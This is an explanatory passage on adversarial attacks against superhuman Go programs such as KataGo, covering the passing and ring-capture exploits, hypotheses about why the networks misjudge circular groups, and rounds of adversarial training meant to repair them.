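Wang and colleagues adapted KataGo's training method into what they call victim-play, in which an adversary with its own network plays against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learns only from positions where it had to move, because training on KataGo's turns too would teach it to imitate KataGo.

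The attack also changes the search. A Go program normally predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, as if it were playing itself. An adversary needs to predict the replies of one particular opponent, including its mistakes. So when the adversary's search reaches a position where it is KataGo's turn, it samples a move from the output of KataGo's policy head. On its own turns, it uses its own network and the usual formula. The search can then find plans that a careful player would refute but that KataGo is likely to allow.

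The policy head predicts KataGo's moves well when KataGo plays without search and less well when it searches. Wang and colleagues also wrote a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of these positions. The computation this requires grows in proportion to KataGo's visits, so they used the policy-head version for training and most of their tests.

An adversary that starts with random weights will lose almost every game to a strong program, which leaves it few wins to learn from. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary to predict who would own each point at the end of the game, which is part of KataGo's training, so that it could learn something from lost games. They also used a curriculum, a series of increasingly strong opponents, drawn from the networks the KataGo project has published from its whole training history. The adversary moved on to a later network once it won more than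 half its games. After it reached the strongest network, the attackers increased KataGo's search in steps and required a win rate of 75 percent before each increase.

The researchers did not start from a copy of KataGo because copying the weights would have required more access than they allowed themselves. It also might have produced a player that was only stronger at Go in general, and they wanted an opponent that wins by exploiting a specific flaw in KataGo.

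### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary trained only against KataGo playing without search. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games after 20.4 GPU-days of training, 0.13 percent of what KataGo's training took.

The adversary secures one corner of the board and scatters stones through the rest, where KataGo surrounds them. A human would consider the scattered stones dead and the game over. KataGo passes, the adversary passes in reply, and the computer scores the board without removing those stones. The adversary gets points for its corner, but KataGo gets few for its much larger area because the adversary's stones are still in it.

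In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the 3 games in which it did not pass. After its last move before the end, its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5 percent in every game. It predicted a lead of 134.5 points on average, but was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's value head predicted a 98.6 percent chance of winning, almost exactly the adversary's true win rate. A neural network can therefore evaluate such positions correctly, and Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's self-play had included too few of them.

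KataGo lost under rules it had practiced. Its network receives the rules as part of its input, and these rules were at least as common in its training as any other set. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the program's optional features for human-style play. This counts against the view of some observers that KataGo was following human custom, under which passing would have been sensible. The mistake is weak evidence about KataGo's ability to fight for territory, since it would have been far ahead if a human referee had removed the dead stones.

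A small amount of search also stops the attack. The adversary's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits. The version of the adversary that simulates KataGo's full search won 88 percent of games at 8 visits but only 8 percent at 16. By 32 visits, the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stops the attack. The patched KataGo may pass only when it has no legal moves left outside territory that the opponent could not take even with unlimited moves in a row. The adversary lost every game against the patched program. The patch weakens KataGo only slightly in normal play, as the patched version won 456 of 1,000 games against the original when neither used search.

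The patch introduced a fault of its own. In a standoff that Go players call seki, whoever moves first loses stones, so passing is often best. In one such position, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched program has to play, loses its stones in the standoff, and ends up 25.5 points behind. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network, found this fault and repeatedly set up similar standoffs, but it lost to the unpatched KataGo.

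### From a small inner group to a captured ring

Wang and colleagues repeated the attack on the patched program and got a very different adversary. Its strategy centers on a cyclic group, a connected group of stones that forms a large ring. Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which the adversary plays White and KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits.

White's opening moves are poor, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances rises above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small square group in the top left that is dead by ordinary standards. It makes most of its other moves near the edges and leaves the center to KataGo, which may be why KataGo later fails to respond to so many threats there.

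KataGo's stones close around the small group and join into a ring. At move 74, the adversary begins to surround the ring from the outside, which takes more than a hundred moves. Throughout this time, KataGo could save the ring with straightforward moves. Wang and colleagues think someone who had played for only a few months might find these moves.

After move 189, Black can no longer save the ring. It cannot connect to safe black stones or make two eyes, and it will run out of liberties before Black can capture the stones inside. Those supposedly dead stones now help to capture the ring. Play continues for another 109 moves, but Black has lost too much to recover.

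For most of a game like this, KataGo's value head puts its chance of winning above 99 percent. The estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring, though in some games it swings back and forth several times first. The adversary's estimates change more slowly and are less confident. KataGo's network badly overrates the safety of ring-shaped groups, which are rare in normal play.

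The adversary usually wins or loses by a wide margin. *Cyclic attack*, a page of game records from the same project, lists 20 wins for the adversary and gives a margin above 100 points for 18 of them. It also lists four losses, by 127.5 to 282.5 points. The adversary gives up most of the board to set the trap, so it has almost nothing left if the ring escapes.

The strategy also needs a large enough board. In tests on smaller boards, the adversary set up rings and won games only when the board was 12 by 12 or larger.

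The adversary developed the ring strategy gradually, as a Go expert on the team found by studying games from different stages of its training. Early on, it beat weak KataGo networks by exploiting various miscounted liberties, with no strategy that a human could recognize. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, surrounded by single white stones that KataGo could have captured. A minority of these groups were rings. This approach worked well against KataGo without search but almost never at 4,096 visits. The ring became the adversary's main strategy at around 270 million steps, and the adversary took nearly 500 million steps to do well against KataGo with search.

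At the stage when the adversary attacked large groups, its win rate fell against the oldest and weakest network in the curriculum. That network made many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happened to save the group. It was probably no better than the stronger networks at detecting the danger. Stronger networks skip such moves when they are far ahead, which is normally good play but makes them easier for this adversary to beat.

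### How much protection search provides

The finished adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below. Its opponent was the original KataGo without the passing patch, so the results confirm that the strategy does not depend on the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
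| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With the patch, KataGo lost slightly less often at 4,096 visits, in 95.7 percent of games. Estimates from fifty games are quite uncertain. The 95 percent confidence intervals run from about 69 to 91 percent at a million visits and from about 58 to 84 percent at ten million, so the last drop in the table could be chance. Wang and colleagues also ran the ten-million-visit games with 1,024 parallel search threads, which tends to weaken KataGo somewhat at a given number of visits. Still, across the whole table, KataGo clearly loses less often with more visits. At ten million visits, however, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

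More search helps because KataGo can look far enough ahead to see the capture. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary while using 1,600 visits. In each game, they found the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions.

The adversary adapted to greater search by delaying the capture. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to recover and the capture of the ring. The average was 6.4 in games against a KataGo with little search and 8.4 in games that the fully trained adversary won at ten million visits. A longer delay puts the capture deeper in the search tree, where there are many more lines to check. They also gave KataGo a billion visits on each of five positions from games it had lost at a million visits, and it still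 chose a losing move in all five. These positions are harder than average because they came only from games that the adversary won, but a billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use even in computer tournaments.

KataGo's occasional wins also don't show that it recognized the danger. In ten games that the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits, each game had a ring that was complete or missing a single stone. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but didn't, partly because it modeled KataGo as replying without search. In the other six, KataGo broke out, usually with moves that would also have been natural for finishing a won game.

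A better model of KataGo's replies might have raised the adversary's win rates. The adversary lost 9 of its 50 games at a million visits, after holding a winning position in 5 of them. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search in those five positions, it found the right move every time, sometimes with as few as 10 simulated visits. Winning all five games would have raised its win rate from 82 to 92 percent.

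### Amateurs beat the adversary, and an expert copied it

Both adversaries play ordinary Go badly. *Human games*, another page from the project, records their games against Tony Wang, a novice player who helped develop the attack. He beat the ring-building adversary by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black, and the earlier passing adversary by more than 250 points with each color. The attackers also put the ring-building adversary on KGS, an online Go server, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level.

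These games were a slightly unfair test of the adversary, because its search still used KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human players would have helped much. The adversary had already done poorly against versions of KataGo that it wasn't training against, and its strategy depends on the opponent ignoring the trap.

Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on two other superhuman programs without training it further. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 percent) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 percent). Both programs searched tens of thousands of positions per move. The adversary's search again used the wrong model, predicting KataGo's replies rather than those of its actual opponent. Even a few wins are notable because the best humans almost never beat these programs.

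Leela Zero shares KataGo's weakness, even though the adversary rarely beat it. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, showed this by studying the adversary's games and then playing the strategy himself, without help from a computer. He won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, and he also beat both programs at 100,000 visits. The adversary's low win rate against Leela Zero must therefore come largely from the way it had learned to reach the ring, which was fitted to KataGo's play.

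Pelrine won 14 of 15 games on KGS against a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. It was the top-ranked program available there at the time. He captured the ring in the remaining game too, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. He then let it start with three, five and finally nine extra stones on the board, and won each time. A human professional given nine extra stones would expect to beat any opponent.

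His games follow the same plan as the adversary's. In his game against KataGo at 100,000 visits, he had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the board so that KataGo's best local move was to fill the gap in the ring, and by move 122 he had surrounded the ring. KataGo resigned at move 210. Other players have since used the strategy against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. So a person can learn the strategy as a general plan and adapt it to a new opponent, without needing an exact sequence of moves or a finely tuned pattern of stones.

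### A parallel attack on AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues attacked DeepMind's own reproduction of AlphaZero at about the same time. Their exploiter's search also takes the opponent's moves from the opponent's policy head, while AlphaZero searched with 800 simulations per move. They tested two versions of AlphaZero that differed only in how the value head learned. An exploiter trained without a curriculum won about 20 percent of games against one version and 40 percent against the other. The version it beat more often was the stronger player, winning about 77 percent of the games between the two.

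A curriculum made a large difference here as well. Timbers and colleagues first trained the exploiter against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and increased this in steps to 800, which raised its win rate to around 90 percent. Wang and colleagues read the same results less favorably, as 90 percent against AlphaZero without search and 65 percent at 800 simulations. Because nobody outside DeepMind could test this AlphaZero, they estimate only that it may have been anywhere from a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman. The attack on KataGo is therefore stronger evidence that superhuman programs can be exploited. Timbers and colleagues say little about how their exploiter won, so it is hard to tell whether it used one of the same two weaknesses. But their result makes it unlikely that the problem is specific to how KataGo was built.

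### Whether the attackers simply bought the win

A skeptic could say that any program will lose to an opponent with enough computation. The ring-building adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, about 14 percent of what KataGo's training took. But Wu's original KataGo was already superhuman after about 513 GPU-days, so the attack took more than four times as many GPU-days as training a superhuman Go program from scratch.

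Much of the adversary's training computation went to running its victim, KataGo. The adversary played about a million training games, under 2 percent of the number used to train KataGo, but late in the curriculum KataGo was searching up to 131,072 positions before each move. The adversary was already winning 94 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits when it had used 7.6 percent as much computation as KataGo's training.

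Wang and colleagues accept that someone might find a more efficient way to train a Go program and beat KataGo by playing better, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. They therefore tested their adversary against amateurs. It lost to a novice, which it would not have done if computation had given it general skill at Go. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with between 128 and 600 visits of its own, and searching more did not help.

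The discovery depended on computation. The team also tried simple scripted strategies, such as playing random moves around the edge of the board or mirroring KataGo's moves, but none worked well once KataGo used even 4 visits. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had practiced with it, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either weakness before. Finding the ring strategy took over two thousand GPU-days, but Pelrine needed only the game records to use it.

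## Why Go programs misjudge circular groups

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo were trained separately, but all three lose to players who know the ring strategy. David Wu, KataGo's author, tested positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another reimplementation of AlphaZero. They all misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. The cause is therefore probably something the programs share, such as the type of network or the way they learn. Wu proposed an explanation in early 2023 in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post about the attack.

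### Counting liberties around a loop

All four programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer computes new values for every point on the board from the previous layer's values in the 3-by-3 block around that point. Information therefore moves only one point per layer, apart from a few steps in KataGo that average over the whole board. To count a long group's liberties, the network has to relay partial counts from stone to stone over many layers, which Wu compares to a game of telephone.

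He suspects that training produces roughly this procedure. Each stone takes the liberty count arriving from one neighbor, adds its own liberties, and passes the sum to the neighbor on the other side. The same happens in the opposite direction. A stone's estimate for the whole group is its own liberties plus the counts arriving from both sides.

Suppose 12 black stones, numbered 1 to 12, form a straight line. Stones 3, 6, 9 and 12 have one liberty each, and White occupies all the remaining points next to the line, so the group has four liberties. If the line is bent into the outline of a 4-by-4 square, so that stone 12 touches stone 1, and the same stones keep their liberties, the group still has four. The table gives the estimate at stone 1, which has no liberties of its own.

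| Layers of relaying | Estimate on the line | Estimate on the ring | True number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 24 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 36 | 4 | 24 | 4 |

On the line, the count stops growing once it reaches the ends, but the ring has no ends, so the same four liberties are counted again in both directions. In general, if a ring of n stones has S liberties, the estimate grows by 2S every n layers. Stopping after six layers would give the right answer for this ring but miss half the liberties on the line. KataGo's network has more than 40 layers, enough to go around this ring three times.

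The error disappears if the procedure records which points it has already counted. Wu notes that programmers make the same mistake when they write code to explore a network of connected points and forget to check which ones it has already visited. Such code works on trees, where branches never rejoin, but fails on loops. In a neural network, keeping this record would use capacity that could serve other purposes, and the correct procedure is probably harder to learn.

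Small rings should cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the ring of stones around a one-point eye, and such rings are common in training. Large rings that are not already safe for other reasons are much rarer. Wu estimates that they occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games, based partly on how rarely notable cases appear in top professional play, which is only once every few years. KataGo trained on more than 50 million games, so even at this rate, tens of thousands of them could have included a large ring. But training reduces the average error over all games, and a fault that matters in fewer than one game in a thousand adds very little to that average.

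### Evidence from edited positions

The blog post's author doubted that this explanation was complete, since KataGo correctly handles simpler problems in which a group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his explanation, because the errors appear specifically when there is a large ring. He had taken positions that KataGo misjudged and edited them so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a ring but the group inside remained enclosed. The error disappeared in many of these positions. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside.

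These edits are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. They are weaker evidence for repeated counting, since any procedure that handles loops badly would fail in the same positions. Wu was more than 70 percent confident in the broader idea that convolutional networks and a shortage of data are the main reasons, but he allowed that the details of the counting procedure might be wrong.

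Miscounted liberties alone can't easily explain why KataGo misjudges circular groups. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), a study of Leela Zero's network, points out that KataGo's inputs include hand-made features such as liberty counts. According to Wu's 2019 paper, the liberty features mark stones whose group has one, two or three liberties, so KataGo's network doesn't have to work out that a ring has only two left. Yet its estimate of its winning chances often stays above 99 percent until one move before the capture.

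Miscounted eyes would explain the misjudgment better than miscounted liberties. In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu advised researchers to investigate eyes first, because his experiments suggested that the same error affects them. Two eyes keep a group alive even if it has no other liberties, so a network that counts one eye twice around a ring will rate the ring as safe however few liberties are left. An inflated liberty count has less predictable effects, because the number of liberties a group needs depends on the groups it is fighting.

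### Differences at layer 26

To look for the error inside KataGo's network, Wang and colleagues made pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring and one without. They changed the color of one stone or two adjacent stones, or moved a stone by one intersection, to make or break the ring. These edits changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the liberty counts, the best next moves or the life or death of any group. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently.

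The activations in each layer form 256 channels, each with one value for every point on the board. In layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly between the ring and the broken ring. Earlier layers showed nothing comparable. The same channels stood out in a position built by hand, in one from a game between a team member and KataGo, and in one based on a game played by the adversary. The difference was fainter in the last position, where the ring was actually safe. As a control, Wang and colleagues compared two positions in which the ring was already broken, and the channels did not stand out.

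They also gave the same ring position to two versions of the network, one from before KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training and one from after. The same channels differed again, so the later training changed the network's activations much as breaking the ring did. The channels are therefore unlikely to be responding to some unrelated effect of moving a stone.

The error may start before the layer-26 channels. When Wang and colleagues compared nine versions of KataGo, the newest, which had trained on ring positions, began to diverge gradually after layer 11 and clearly around layers 21 and 22. They conclude that these channels may not be the root cause, although the channels appear to be the most strongly affected. The channels also changed over the entire board, whereas a relayed count would presumably show up mainly along the stones of the ring. The wider change looks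 more like a later summary, such as an estimate of who is winning, that depends on the faulty judgment.

The comparison also shows only a correlation. A stronger test would overwrite these channels in a ring position with their values from the broken ring and check whether the network's evaluation improves. If it did, researchers could repeat the procedure in earlier layers to find where the error first appears. Wang and colleagues suggest these channels as targets for such interventions.

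*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* used this type of test on Leela Zero to study ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and every move forces a reply. A stone far away can decide whether the chase succeeds. The researchers found a small set of components that caused the network's judgment of these distant stones, including one very early channel that mattered far more than the rest. A Leela Zero contributor commented under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that a related group had looked at liberty counting but had not got very far.

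Other work has tested only whether a network contains information about a concept. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used 10,000 games with human comments and tried to predict from a network's intermediate values when a comment would mention a term such as "atari" (a group has one liberty left). A successful prediction does not show how the network reaches its judgment, or whether that judgment is right for circular groups.

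### A Go program without convolutions

If relaying counts from point to point causes the error, a network that can connect distant points directly might avoid it. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this with a vision transformer in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Their network divides the board into 2-by-2 patches. In every layer, each patch can draw on information from every other patch, so a signal can cross the board in one step.

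No strong Go program of this kind existed, so they trained one from scratch by self-play for 563 GPU-days. They estimate that with 32,768 visits per move it plays at about the level of the best humans. As a further check, they arranged three games against two professionals, and the program won two of the games.

They then trained the original ring-building adversary against the transformer for another 409 GPU-days. Afterward, it won 78 percent of games when the transformer used 65,536 visits. It won on crowded boards by capturing rings that had only small groups inside them. *Vision transformer*, the project's page of games from this experiment, also records a win by Kellin Pelrine, who used the strategy by hand at the same setting.

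Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against the transformer at 512 visits, well below the setting at which the program matches top professionals. Still, the transformer sometimes lost to an adversary that novices can beat and that had learned its strategy against a different type of network. The transformer also misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11.

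Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. Their result shows that a program can have the weakness without them, so the slow spread of information from point to point cannot be the general explanation. But it doesn't rule out that KataGo counts liberties or eyes repeatedly, because the transformer could fail in a different way. Before the experiment, Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would do better.

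The experiment kept KataGo's input features and output layers. The transformer was trained with less than 4 percent of the computation used for the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked, so it had less opportunity to learn about rings. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper transformer or another design might solve the problem. They also mention a hybrid of the two network types that other researchers tested on ring positions. The hybrid made fewer mistakes than a convolutional network of similar size but was still vulnerable, so the architecture may affect how serious the weakness is.

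KataGo's developers have since also adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, a 2026 notice from AI Sensei, an online service for analyzing Go games, reports that the transformers play significantly better with the same number of playouts and misread complicated fights less often. These improvements are in ordinary positions, which the first transformer also played well.

The shortage of data remains a plausible cause because it affects both types of network. A transformer can compare distant points directly, but it still has to identify which stones form a group and avoid counting anything twice. If a simpler rule gives the right answer in more than 99.9 percent of games, a network of any architecture may learn that rule instead.

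The games against professionals provide a second example of a strong program failing where its training data were thin, though the evidence is only one game. The transformer lost its first game to Ryan Li after falling behind in a complicated corner pattern known as the flying dagger, which earlier programs had also played badly. KataGo's developers had dealt with that weakness by starting some self-play games from hand-picked positions. Tseng and colleagues did not have those positions, and *Vision transformer* notes that the weakness came back. Li agreed to avoid the pattern in a rematch, which the program won.

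### Why self-play rarely produces the trap

With convolutions ruled out as the general cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely candidate, though they note that the fault could lie with deep learning more broadly. They suggest that a program that plays only against an identical opponent may explore less and learn a flawed way of judging groups.

This could happen with rings. To set the trap, a player has to give up most of the board in the hope of capturing one huge group. In self-play, the same network plays both sides. It rates the ring as safe, so surrounding it looks like a waste of moves, and the search explores other moves instead. The capture almost never happens, and the network gets almost no examples that would correct its estimate. If this account is right, self-play helps cause the shortage of data that Wu described.

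The adversary avoided this problem because it trained against a fixed version of KataGo and learned its own evaluation from the results of those games. Once it had captured a few large groups, its network could learn that such groups were worth attacking, even though KataGo's network still rated them as safe.

In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang reported that some people who study systems of several agents consider it "textbook level material" that simple self-play fails to produce unexploitable players. The mathematical guarantees apply to idealized methods such as fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly finds a best response to the average of everything its opponent has done so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, these averages approach an equilibrium. KataGo's self-play uses neither exact best responses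 nor an average over its whole history.

Nobody should have expected KataGo to be unexploitable, but that is only a reason to expect some weakness, not one that a beginner could avoid or that independently trained programs would share. Go has no hidden information, so a perfect player would not need to randomize, as players must in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to something. A program that judged rings correctly could beat the adversary without playing worse against anyone else. The ring weakness therefore comes from something the programs failed to learn, not from the rules of Go.

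Self-play and the network's limitations can also make each other worse. Another commenter in the same discussion imagined a network that cannot recognize rings in general. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to guard against them there. The opponent then moves to another corner, and the network adapts again but forgets what it learned about the first. Training could cycle through the four corners indefinitely. Practice against an exploiter might therefore not be enough if the network learns each case separately.

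### Training against populations and toward equilibrium

Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both point to other training methods that might leave fewer weaknesses. One group replaces the single opponent with a population of opponents. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, learned in a league that included agents trained specifically to exploit the main players. Policy-space response oracles, a more general method, repeatedly calculates a good mixture of the policies found so far, trains a new policy to beat that mixture, and adds the new policy to the population.

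How a training population gets its variety matters a great deal for circular groups. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo learned independently, but a league of these four would have no player that sets the trap, and all of them would misjudge it. Adding more programs of the same kind would probably not help. The league would need members trained to beat the others, which is essentially how Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. It would have to repeat such an attack many times, and large populations brought only a modest benefit even in the small games that Czempin and Gleave studied.

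Other methods aim directly at an equilibrium. Counterfactual regret minimization tracks how much better each alternative would have done at each decision, and gradually shifts play toward the better ones. In two-player poker, the average of the resulting strategies approaches an equilibrium, and a program based on this method beat professional players. Wang and colleagues note that the method is difficult to apply to games with very many states, such as Go.

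DeepNash, another DeepMind program, approximates an equilibrium differently, by modifying the reward during training so that the players' strategies converge instead of cycling. This worked in Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces whose game tree is 10¹⁷⁵ times larger than that of Go, so size alone is no obstacle. Tseng and colleagues think this approach or a population method might discover strategies like the ring attack and train programs to withstand them.

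That remains a conjecture for Go. Wins against poker professionals are impressive but don't rule out a similar weakness, since KataGo could beat professionals while it had the ring weakness. The relevant test is to train an adversary against the finished program, and none of the methods tried in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) passed it, even in smaller games.

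## Attempts to repair KataGo

Researchers have run that test on KataGo several times since December 2022, when its developers began training it against the ring strategy. A rule about when KataGo may pass had easily stopped the passing exploit, but nobody has found a comparable rule for rings. Switching to a transformer did not remove the weakness either, so the main repairs train the network on more examples. These repairs have been very effective against known adversaries but much less effective against new ones.

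### Starting self-play games inside the trap

Because self-play lacked rings, KataGo's developers started some games from handwritten positions in which the trap was already partly built. KataGo plays both sides from there as usual. The capture is close enough for the search to find, and the network learns from the results that the ring was in danger. The developers had already used this method for the flying dagger. About 14 percent of KataGo's self-play games start from unusual positions of various kinds.

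Tseng and colleagues report that at first only 0.08 percent of games started from ring positions. The developers added more positions as online players discovered other versions of the trap, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

This small change made KataGo much better at beating the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page of results from the attackers' project, covers a KataGo network from May 2023 that had received five months of this training. The network beat the original adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without using any search. The undefended network had lost practically every game under those conditions.

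Wang and colleagues then re-attacked the defended program by training the original adversary for another 168 million steps against the May 2023 network. The adversary won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 7 of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. With only 40 games, the second result is compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. The adversary still won by capturing rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

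### A narrow attack and a large ring

Tseng and colleagues next attacked the strongest KataGo network from the end of 2023, which had received more than three times as much training on ring positions as the May network. They continued training the adversary that had beaten the May network. Because KataGo was still improving, they repeatedly updated the victim to the latest KataGo network over several months. The resulting adversary won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

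This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, while the original adversary's games had varied more. Tseng and colleagues suspect that fewer versions of the trap worked after KataGo's training, so the adversary had to be more exact.

KataGo's developers added positions from these games to the program's training in February 2024. This repair worked faster than the first, which had taken several hundred million training steps to have a large effect. The same adversary won 3 percent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits.

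For the next re-attack, Tseng and colleagues took the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. After 293 GPU-days, it won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536. This adversary makes the ring longer and larger. *Positional adversarial training*, the project's page on these attacks, describes a game in which KataGo, using 65,536 visits, closed the ring itself on move 198 and so lost its last chance to save it. The adversary captured the ring on move 233.

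The rise from 27 to 56 percent at 65,536 visits doesn't mean that KataGo had become easier to beat. The large-ring adversary also won 35 percent of games against the December 2023 network at this setting, more than the adversary trained against that network. The earlier adversary had probably settled on a version of the trap that was hard to improve. A win rate depends on both the adversary's skill and the victim's weakness, so small differences between these figures are weak evidence of whether a repair helped.

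Kellin Pelrine again learned the attacks from the game records. With the narrow version of the trap, he needed more than 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits. He succeeded when his last threat to the ring also threatened to capture something else of value, which may have drawn KataGo's search away from the ring. With the large ring, he beat the same network on his third attempt, even though KataGo was using 4,096 visits.

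### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary from a much earlier version of the original, one that had not yet learned to capture rings, hoping this would encourage it to explore. The adversary first learned to prolong games with repeated captures until they hit the move limit, when the training software scored the board as it stood. By the time the researchers began counting such games as losses, 59 percent of games were ending this way.

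The adversary then found a strategy that involves no ring. It won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after training with about 6 percent as much computation as that network.

The strategy depends on the superko rule, which forbids a move that recreates an earlier board position. Without some rule of this kind, players could capture and recapture the same stones forever. Consider three points in a row, with a KataGo stone on the middle point and nothing on the other two. The shape works as follows:

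1. KataGo adds a stone on the left point.
2. The adversary plays on the right point and captures both stones.
3. KataGo would like to play in the middle again and capture the adversary's new stone. This would leave one KataGo stone in the middle and nothing on either side, exactly as at the start, so the rule forbids it.
4. The adversary uses its next turn to secure the space.

An adversary has induced KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. The adversary sets this up next to one of its own groups that should be dead, and the gift provides the second eye the group needs to live. In one game on *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. It first offered two stones on move 206, when doing so was still harmless. Its gift on move 344 revived one of the adversary's groups, another on move 366 revived a second group, and KataGo lost by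 10.5 points.

KataGo was trained with the superko rule, and its network has an input that marks moves the rule forbids. But this input can't mark the recapture as forbidden until the adversary has taken the two stones, which is too late. Offering the stones also makes no sense under other rules, since KataGo would gain nothing even if it could recapture.

David Wu found that the network's outputs for these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule, even though the rule decides the game there. Similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, but the moves usually come in a different order and the shape is harmless. The exact version of the rule matters in fewer than one position in a thousand. Wu's best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as safe, even in the rare cases where it isn't.

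He describes the error as a blind spot only two or three moves deep. The policy head and the value head both miss it, but a search that follows the line for a few moves reaches a position where the adversary's group is plainly alive. This explains why the gift attack fades quickly with more search, with a sharp drop above 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy it only against KataGo at a single visit. At 256 and 512 visits he could still build the shapes, but KataGo did not offer the stones. Search has to look much further ahead to detect a doomed ring, because the ring can be doomed long before its capture.

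This weakness predates the training on ring positions, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions. The gift adversary still never won a game against the original victim, even at 4 visits, so its way of reaching the shape evidently suited only the network it had trained against. After the developers added gift positions in February 2024, the gift adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. The re-attack on that network started from a ring-building adversary, so it doesn't show whether another version of the gift would still work.

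### Nine rounds of attack and defense

KataGo's developers added positions to its training after other people had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues instead tried iterated adversarial training, which generates its own attacks. They began with the original KataGo network and the original ring-building adversary. In each round, they trained KataGo against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until KataGo's win rate stopped improving. They then froze KataGo and trained the adversary against it.

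KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary, more than 200 times the share that started from ring positions in December 2022. It played the rest against itself to preserve its general skill. In preliminary experiments, too few self-play games weakened its ordinary play, and too many slowed its progress in learning to defend against the adversary.

In every round, KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of games against the latest adversary at 256 visits. The final version also beat all earlier adversaries, probably because games from all earlier rounds stayed in KataGo's training data. But KataGo rarely won every game, even against an opponent whose basic strategy is very weak, and it still lost regularly when it used only a few visits.

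After the ninth repair, Tseng and colleagues trained a ninth adversary. It won 59 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 42 percent when KataGo used 65,536, although it had trained only against KataGo at 512 visits or fewer.

All nine adversaries captured rings, with variations. The second built a very large group inside the ring. The fourth, fifth and sixth claimed an area first and let KataGo invade it, so that KataGo's own stones cut off a small group and formed the ring around it. The ninth used a small diamond shape as the inner group. Capturing the inner group before the ring dies works as a defense against all of them, so a human player would hardly notice a difference in difficulty. But KataGo's network learned to cope with one variation and still failed against the next.

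The ninth adversary also beat KataGo's official December 2023 network, which it had never trained against, winning 66 percent of games at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. The two victims had learned from different examples by different methods, but both were still vulnerable to the same attack.

The repair made KataGo somewhat weaker in normal play. The original network won 66 percent of games against the final one when both used 4,096 visits, though both were far stronger than any human.

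### Two adversaries with a different history

Each adversary in the nine rounds was trained from the one before it, so KataGo might have learned to counter only closely related adversaries. Tseng and colleagues therefore attacked the final victim with two more adversaries that had never played against the intermediate versions.

The first adversary began from the same early starting point as the gift adversary but learned to capture rings anyway. Its training used less than 5 percent as much computation as its victim's. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits and 4 percent at 4,096 visits.

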